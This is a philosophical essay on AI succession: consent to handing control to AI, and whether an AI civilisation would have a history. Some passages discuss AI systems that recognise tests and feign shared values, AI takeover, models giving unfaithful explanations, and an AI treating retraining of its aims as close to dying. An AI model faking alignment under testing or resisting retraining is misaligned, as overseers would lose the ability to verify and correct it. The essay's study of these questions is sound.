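Whether people choose their successors matters partly because of what happens to those who lose control. A thief might play a stolen violin better than its owner and look after it more carefully, but the owner would still have a complaint. Choosing also lets people check what they are getting. Suppose 10% of possible AI systems would make good successors. A system that takes over by accident then has a 10% chance of being good, or less if the worst systems are the most likely to seek power. Now suppose people use a test that 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones pass. A system that passes has a 33% chance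 of being good, which rises to 69% if it also passes a second, independent test of the same kind.

But these figures are unreliable if the systems can tell when people are testing them. In an interview with Patel, Carlsmith asked listeners to imagine waking up to find Nazi children training them to be good Nazi soldiers. An adult could learn the children's rules, say all the right things, and recognise an obviously fake chance to escape, without sharing their values. Patel objected that an AI system is more like a toddler, who grows up during the training and may really absorb its teachers' values. Carlsmith agreed that much of the hope for alignment depends on this. To judge whether an AI system would be a worthy successor, people would have to know which description was right.

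In the same interview, Carlsmith placed takeovers on a spectrum from those in which people had handed over most of the power to those in which AI systems had taken it for themselves. He tends to think takeovers are safer when people handed over the power, but people who automated their police and courts because of competition would hardly have chosen a successor, even if they had agreed to each step. He wants a "really developed understanding" of what would probably happen before anyone goes ahead. Kulveit points out that successionists sometimes defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be good, and then treat it as support for whatever handover is likely to happen by default. A much wiser humanity might choose a handover after long reflection, but that wouldn't make the default one any better.

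### Before and after they exist

Bales allows that AI systems could justly have most of the control in a society where they outnumbered humans, but even if they could, it wouldn't follow that people should create that society.

Families already distinguish between deciding whether to have a child and deciding how to treat one who exists. A couple with four children and a small house can reasonably decide not to have a fifth, because there is nobody yet to whom they owe a place in the family. If they have one anyway, they owe her that place and can't give her less food because the house was already full.

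This gives whoever builds the first conscious AI systems a great deal of power. A company that created a trillion of them without asking anyone would have changed what was fair for everybody else. The new minds' claims would still stand, because the company would have done wrong and they would not have. Similarly, most New Zealanders today descend from people who arrived after 1840. Hardly anyone thinks they should leave, or that their staying justifies how some of their ancestors acquired the land. If humans want a say in whether they become a minority, they need it before anyone creates conscious AI systems in such numbers.

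### Who could agree on humanity's behalf

If a handover requires consent, the heads of AI companies can't give it, since most people never chose them. A treaty between governments would be better, though many governments didn't win an honest election. A worldwide referendum is perhaps the most promising method.

Suppose 80% of humanity voted to hand over control to worthy successors. In an ordinary election, the losers have a reason to accept the result, because they can campaign and perhaps win next time. After a permanent handover there would be no next time, so one of the main justifications for majority rule would not apply to the 1.6 billion people who voted against it. Requiring everyone to agree would be fairer to them, but a single objector could then block a handover forever.

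Future generations couldn't vote. Kulveit argues that present humans have no right to make decisions on the scale of extinction for all the people who might come later, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to bring them here. The point about ancestors is weak, because many of them would also have been appalled by religious freedom or votes for women. The point about descendants is stronger. But every generation makes some permanent decisions for later ones, for example by letting a species die out, so this point supports keeping the decision open for as long as possible rather than never making it.

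Sutton doubts that people have much power to give or withhold consent, since most have no influence over atom bombs or states. The title of his conversation with Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, is stronger still. But this view is hard to reconcile with his wish for voluntary change. If no one can speak for humanity, as he claims in the first step of his argument, then no one has the authority to give the future away. Nor is a succession voluntary if it would happen whatever people said.

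Smaller, reversible handovers are easier to justify. A city could put an AI system in charge for ten years, and people who disliked the idea could move away. Its neighbours would learn something from the result. Consent to a trial like this wouldn't mean consent to permanent AI rule over everyone, but the experience would give people much better grounds for deciding about it.

### Three successors

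Suppose an AI successor takes over the leading role permanently while humans survive, and compare how these views would treat three versions of it.

| View | Conscious and kind | Conscious but indifferent to humans | Capable but not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Welcome it, if nobody is forced | Welcome it only if people lose little | No reason to give way |
| Williams | People may refuse | People may refuse | People may refuse |
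| Shulman and Bostrom | Share, with most resources going to it | Share, with guarantees for people | It has no obvious claim to a share |
| Carlsmith | Perhaps, if people choose it knowingly | Very hard to justify choosing | Very hard to justify choosing |

The first successor seems the easiest to accept, but it is unlikely to take over without asking. A being that cared about people would care that most of them wanted to keep running their own affairs. It might overrule them to prevent an atrocity, as in Luck's story about the war of conquest, but if it seized permanent control for any lesser reason, people would have reason to doubt its kindness. A worthy successor would probably wait for an invitation, and might decline if it thought people didn't understand what they were offering.

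The views differ most sharply over a case in which a trillion AI systems with rich and happy lives gradually squeeze eight billion humans onto poorer land. Someone who only adds up happiness would have to call this a great improvement. Shiller would object to the squeezing, because he rules out force and large losses for living people. But if the squeezing were already over, his principle about future generations would give no reason to want the humans back. Williams's loyalty to humans would give a reason, and so would the humans' complaint about being displaced. Like an evicted family's complaint, it doesn't weaken as the number of happy new tenants grows.

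Hardly anyone would choose the third for its own sake, though a few philosophers think that a system's goals might matter even if it felt nothing. Because humans survive in this version, the world would still contain some conscious beings. Whether the future was good would depend on how the machines treated humans and whether the machines created any other beings with good lives.

The first and third might also be impossible to tell apart from the outside. A system that had learned from kind people's writing could comfort the dying and ask after their grandchildren whether or not it felt anything. Keeping a thriving human population would limit the loss if we mistook one for the other. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, this takes 0.01% of resources, which even a committed successionist should be willing to set aside.

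## Whether events directed by non-humans would be history

Harari wrote that history would continue after humans stopped dominating it, but this isn't obvious. Glaciers advanced and retreated long before there were people, and geologists can describe their movements in detail, yet few would call this history in the sense that the French Revolution is. Events in a civilisation run by AI systems might be closer to either case.

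### Harari's definition without the biology

Harari defines history as the interaction between biology and culture. By that definition, history would continue under AI rule for as long as humans survived. For example, people would still get hungry, and their culture would still have rules about fasting, though AI systems would write them.

But AI systems have no hunger or sex drive. Suppose they settled another star system without any humans, founded cities, and split into factions that went to war over how to live. Taken literally, Harari's definition implies that none of this would be history, because nobody involved had a body like ours. One could fix the definition by replacing hunger with whatever the systems needed, such as electricity, but then it would no longer depend on biology.

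Culture alone does not seem to be enough to make events history, since many animals have culture in the broad sense of habits they learn from one another. Male humpback whales off eastern Australia sometimes take up a new song, which spreads from group to group across the South Pacific within a few years. This is a change in whale culture, but it still seems closer to the glaciers than to the revolution because, as far as anyone knows, no whale had a reason for preferring the new song that it could have defended to another whale.

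### The emperor's edict

The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood made reasons central to history in *The Idea of History*, published in 1946, three years after his death. He describes a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. Besides translating the words, the historian has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what else he could have done, and understand why he might have chosen this course. Collingwood calls this re-enacting the emperor's thought.

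A natural event such as a landslide has causes but no reasons, so it offers nothing like this to re-enact. In *The Climate of History*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty (2009) quotes a passage in which Collingwood makes the same distinction within human life. The historian is interested in the customs people invent to satisfy their appetites, not in the fact that they "eat and sleep and make love". This is close to Harari's picture of religion and hunger, except that Collingwood treats hunger as part of nature, not history.

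By this standard, it doesn't matter in itself that a decision-maker is a machine. Suppose an AI system that runs a port closes it for a month. If the system considered inspecting every ship but closed the port because a disease was spreading faster than inspectors could work, a historian could think through that decision as she would the emperor's edict. If the closure came from calculations that corresponded to no reason anyone could state, she could explain only what caused it, as a geologist explains a landslide.

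Collingwood made the stronger claim that a historian can revive the same act of thought, not just a similar one. When he grasped that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, he thought he was repeating Euclid's own act. Robson (2024) notes in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* that philosophers have mostly ignored or rejected this claim. A historian probably needs only the weaker claim that she can reach the same conclusion for the same reasons.

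The stronger claim, though, seems to apply to computers too. Collingwood denied that he and Euclid were like "two different typewriters", because he thought a mind was a set of activities and not a machine. But if the same activity can occur in two men who lived more than two thousand years apart, it is hard to see why it couldn't also occur in a computer. According to a well-known story in computer science, an early geometry program proved this theorem by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, as Pappus of Alexandria had done some sixteen centuries before. Even if the program repeated Pappus's thought, it wasn't doing history, since it had no information about Pappus and Collingwood held that historians have to know they are thinking historically.

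Today's language models readily give reasons for their answers, but these may not be the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Emperors also gave misleading reasons, praising the public good when they needed money. Collingwood says that historians criticise their authorities rather than believe them. Misleading explanations therefore don't rule out a history of AI decisions, as long as the decisions have real reasons for historians to find.

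### Germs, climate and the difference between influence and decision

Germs, climate and geography have always shaped events, so someone might object that rule by AI systems would just add another non-human force. Chakrabarty gives an example. People began farming about ten thousand years ago, after changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt had ended the last Ice Age and the temperature had settled in a range that suited wild grasses such as wheat and barley. Humans had no control over these changes, and every city since has depended on them.

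Influencing events is different from deciding them. In 1520 the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac drove the Spaniards out of his capital, and a few months later he died of smallpox, which they had brought with them. The disease killed a large part of his people and helped Hernán Cortés take the city the following year. The leaders of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, also helped Cortés, but they chose to do so after arguing about whether to ally with him. A historian can ask of them, but not of the virus, what they hoped to gain and why some of them thought the alliance was a mistake.

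Unlike smallpox, an AI ruler would choose between alternatives, taking over the role that Cuitláhuac and the Tlaxcalan leaders had, and people could lose out as a result of its choices. That would be a much bigger change than a new disease or a colder century, even if the disease killed more people.

However, the distinction between influence and decision doesn't fully match the distinction between non-humans and humans. Chakrabarty argues that by burning fossil fuels, humans have become a geological force that changes atmospheric chemistry and sea level. In his view, this breaks down the old separation between human history and natural history. He quotes a 1938 booklet in which Stalin claimed that geography couldn't determine how societies developed, because Europe had gone through three social systems in 3,000 years while its geography had hardly changed. Many historians of the time made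 a similar assumption, which no longer holds if the climate can change drastically within a few generations.

Chakrabarty describes this new geological epoch, which some scientists call the Anthropocene, as "an unintended consequence of human choices". A historian can work out why a miner dug coal in 1850 and why a family bought a car in 1955. Billions of such decisions together warmed the planet, but nobody had a reason for warming it as a whole. At that scale, the warming is more like an Ice Age than a deliberate act, so the historian has no reasoning to re-enact.

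Influence over events can become a decision once those who have it know its effects. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. After that, historians could ask why governments did so little, and the answers include lobbying, cost and disbelief. Similarly, millions of AI systems might each make sensible choices that together produce a result none had considered. If some of them noticed this and could stop it, carrying on would be a decision.

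### Kojève's contented animals

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris from 1933 to 1939, thought people could survive the end of history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* explains that for Hegel, human history is the history of thought trying to understand itself and its place in the world. Kojève agreed that self-consciousness separates people from animals, but he thought it had to come from conflict. *Romantic bureaucracy*, an essay on Kojève, describes his view that people become fully self-conscious only when they oppose the world and risk their lives. In his account, they do this to make others recognise their worth. Once everyone is recognised in this way, nobody has anything left to fight for, and history ends.

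In a 1946 note, Kojève described the people who would live on after the end of history. They would be safe and content, but they would put up buildings as birds build nests, and their speech would be like the signals of bees. They would have no philosophy because they would no longer try to understand themselves.

This sounds rather like humans living comfortably under AI rule, with everything they need and nothing important to decide. But Kojève's people haven't lost history to a machine or to anyone else. By 1948 he had concluded that history ended in 1806 at the Battle of Jena, when Napoleon defeated Prussia. On this view, both world wars happened after the end of history. A definition of history that leaves them out is too narrow to capture what people fear losing to AI.

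Kojève later softened his picture of life after history. On a visit to Japan in 1959, he encountered the tea ceremony, Noh theatre and flower arranging, which he called snobbery. *Back to the end of history* describes how a footnote in the second edition of his lectures, in 1968, offered this snobbery as an alternative to becoming animals. He thought people could remain human after history ended by caring intensely about doing useless things correctly. He seems right, and anyone who thinks games could give life a point after AI has solved every practical problem relies on a similar idea.

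It is less clear that AI systems could have a history in Kojève's sense. A system that can restore itself from a backup doesn't risk its life by fighting. But it might still risk its aims, since a victorious rival could retrain it to have different ones. For a system that cared about its aims, this might be close to dying.

### A change of subject

In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), the historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon doubts that a posthuman future could be a continuation of human history. In his account, historians since the Enlightenment have mostly followed a single subject, such as a nation or humanity, as it develops. A history of France, for example, treats France in 1700 and France in 1900 as stages of the same thing, even though they were very different. Simon calls a change "unprecedented" when a new subject replaces the old one. He thinks people now expect AI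 and biotechnology to bring about such a change by creating a being that "is no longer or never has been human".

Simon finds the same sense of a break in how people relate to the past. Protesters at South African universities and at Oxford wanted to remove statues of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes, and Simon interprets them as saying that they had nothing in common with the people who put the statues up. He also discusses Samuel Moyn's book *The Last Utopia*, which dates human rights to the 1970s and argues that ideas from Greek philosophy, Christianity or the Enlightenment were not early versions of them.

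A historian could still tell a story that runs from writing to the printing press, to computers, and to AI systems that govern themselves. Simon calls this the "domestication" of the new, because it makes a new thing look like it grew out of an old one. He thinks this now does more harm than good for AI. Bielefeld University's *Recent Publications* page lists his 2022 chapter "Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future".

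His argument establishes less than that title suggests. It is about what Western societies expect, and he says it doesn't matter to him whether any of it will happen. People can also feel cut off from a past that is still shaping them. The protesters at Oxford, for example, were attending a medieval university. AI systems that learned from human writing would have inherited at least as much from the past as the protesters did, whatever anyone felt about it.

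Some breaks are also less complete than they seem. After 1066, French-speaking Normans took over nearly all the great estates in England, and the new king and his court didn't speak the language of most of their subjects. Histories of England continue past the conquest, partly because the villages, the Church and eventually the language did too. A historian could make a similar case for continuity if AI systems kept human universities, laws and arguments going, but Simon would probably be right if they kept nothing.

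He wants to keep the word "history" for a series of new subjects that replace one another, rather than conclude that history would stop. But he ends his book by asking whether this would still be history. *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, a 2021 review of the book, says his theory shows both the future and the past to be "not our own".

### Four possible criteria

These writers suggest four things that might make a course of events history:

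1. **Action for reasons.** Someone chooses between alternatives, and has reasons that others could think through.
2. **Self-understanding.** Those who act know that they have a past and could live differently.
3. **Intelligibility to humans.** People could understand why events happened.
4. **Continuity with human projects.** Those who act are carrying on something that people began.

The third condition can't be necessary. Nobody can read Linear A, the script of the Minoans of ancient Crete, but the Minoans still had a history. Scholars couldn't read Linear B, a later script from the same region, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, but the palace clerks who used it already had a history before then. A civilisation of AI systems too complicated for any human to follow could likewise have a history, and AI historians could write it.

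The fourth condition, continuity, isn't necessary either. Before 1492 the peoples of Peru and China knew nothing of each other and had no projects in common, yet both had histories. Continuity determines whether an AI civilisation's history would continue ours.

Self-understanding is harder to judge, and philosophers have misused it as a test. Hegel told his students that Africa was "no historical part of the World", which was false, and convenient for Europeans who wanted to rule there. His mistake is a reason to set the standard low. People who have never written a history still remember their grandparents and argue about whether the old ways were better, and that seems to be enough to meet it. As far as anyone can tell, whales do not meet this standard.

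### Four cases

| Case | Reasons | Self-understanding | Intelligible to humans | Continues human projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents who argue about how to live | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Not necessarily |
| Automated growth that nobody deliberates about | Only in small steps | No | Only as economics | No |
| A human enclave inside an AI civilisation | Yes, inside it | Yes, inside it | Yes, inside it | Yes, inside it |
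| AI that carries on human science and art | Probably | Perhaps | At first | Yes |

In the first and clearest case, thousands of AI systems disagree about whether to keep copying themselves. The side in favor wins, the population soars, and after a miserable century the systems change their minds. This would be history even if humans understood little of it and the systems had forgotten who built them.

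In the second case, AI-run mines sell to AI-run factories, which build more mines. Each system has something like reasons for what it does, such as ordering copper today because it will cost more tomorrow. But none of these reasons concerns what the mines and factories are for. A historian could explain any single order, but nobody's reasons would explain the growth as a whole. That can be true of a human economy too, but the people in it want products such as bread and can vote for a government that limits pollution. If nobody wanted the products or questioned the direction of the growth, it would be more like the spread of a forest.

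The enclave resembles North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants drive off visitors and which India forbids anyone to approach. The islanders presumably have quarrels, marriages and stories about the past, so they have a history. But they can go on living as they do only because the Indian government allows it. A human enclave's survival would likewise depend on other agents' decisions if the civilisation around it deliberated. If that civilisation were only automated growth, the people in the enclave would have nobody to appeal to, like islanders facing a rising sea.

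The fourth case depends on what carrying on a project involves. A machine that produced a new fugue in Bach's style every minute would hardly be continuing his art, though it would add to his output. Beethoven carried on from Haydn by writing music that Haydn wouldn't have written. AI systems that did the same for physics or painting would change them, and eventually people might be unable to follow. After a few centuries, humans might have the most trouble understanding the systems that had continued human science most faithfully.

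### Would it matter whether it was history?

Calling something history doesn't make it good. The slave trade was history by all four criteria, and many people would have preferred a few centuries in which no history happened. Someone who cares only about welfare can ignore whether events count as history, and would welcome automated growth if it happened to fill the galaxy with happy beings.

If the members of a civilisation ask how they should live, they have some chance of noticing that it has gone wrong. Automated growth includes no such check, and would continue whether it produced happiness, misery or only more mines. People living under AI rule would also have more to hope for from agents who acted for reasons, because even from a weak position they could argue with such agents, which would be pointless with an automated process.

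The answer also matters because people's own lives may depend on what comes after them. In *The Afterlife* (2012), a series of lectures, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that most people would feel "profound dismay", and that few would shrug this off on the grounds that they wouldn't be there to see it, or judge it by adding up all the joy and suffering that the asteroid would prevent.

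Part of their dismay would be for friends and children who would die young. To exclude this, Scheffler also uses the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone is infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his prediction of widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". If he is right, people's confidence that others will live on after them does more to make their activities seem worthwhile than any belief that they themselves will survive death.

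Scheffler thinks projects are especially vulnerable if they may succeed only long after the people working on them have died, or if they are valuable mainly because they will benefit many people over a long time. Cancer research meets both conditions, and many efforts to reform institutions or protect the environment meet at least one. Art and scholarship are less clear cases, though they usually need an audience.

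He admits that his predictions are guesses about how people would react to something that has never happened. He also accepts that humanity will die out eventually. That doesn't seem to stop anyone from studying cancer today, so what matters must be that the end is not too near. Another objection is that people who expected humanity to end could fill their lives with other projects, such as friendship or music. They might then have lives as good as anyone's and still be right to mourn the lack of a future.

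Scheffler's "afterlife" consists of other people living on, so it would survive a loss of control to AI in which nobody died. A cancer researcher could still hope that her work would help patients in a hundred years. A campaigner for prison reform would have less reason to hope, because she needs later generations to keep and improve her law, and under AI rule they could do so only if the AI systems let them. The argument therefore gives people a strong reason to care about human survival, but a weaker reason to care about human control, which applies mainly to those whose projects depend on later human decisions.

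### Could machines be our heirs?

If humans died out, or stopped doing certain things, AI systems might take over the projects they left behind. Whether this would be any comfort depends on what each project requires of whoever continues it.

Some projects only need someone to finish them, but others also need people to use the result. Antoni Gaudí worked on the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, from 1883 until his death in 1926, knowing that others would have to complete it. Robots could lay the remaining stones as well as any mason, but Gaudí was building a place of worship, and finishing it would achieve little of what he wanted if no one would ever pray there. Similarly, a cure for cancer is no use to a world without patients. Mathematics seems to depend less on people using it. Someone who had spent her life on an unsolved problem might be glad to know that an AI system would solve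 it one day, though she might also want somebody to understand the answer and enjoy it.

Other projects need heirs who value them. Scheffler argues that valuing something means believing that it is valuable, feeling emotions about it, regarding those emotions as deserved, and seeing reasons to act for its sake. An AI system might guard Bach's manuscripts and treat damp as a reason to turn on the heating, yet feel nothing about the music. It would protect what people had valued without valuing it in Scheffler's sense. Whether an AI system could value anything in that sense depends partly on whether it could be conscious.

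Scheffler also thinks people want a personal relation to the future. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout on his argument, people like to think of the world after their death as a party they had to leave early, rather than "a gathering of strangers". Machines might not be strangers in this sense, since a system that had read a woman's letters and diaries could know far more about her than her great-great-grandchildren, most of whom wouldn't remember her name.

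Heirs don't have to be descendants either. The Bach Collegium Japan has performed and recorded Bach's church cantatas since 1990, and few listeners would deny that it carries on his tradition. Its members are heirs because they love the music, argue about how it should sound and teach it to others. AI systems would have a reasonable claim to be heirs too if they did all of this, but not if they only stored the recordings.

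People's reactions to such heirs would probably vary widely. In the world of *The Children of Men*, a mathematician might find comfort in the thought that machines would carry on her work, while a couple who had wanted grandchildren might find none. Scheffler's argument can't settle who is right, because it starts from what people actually care about, and the mathematician and the couple care about different things.
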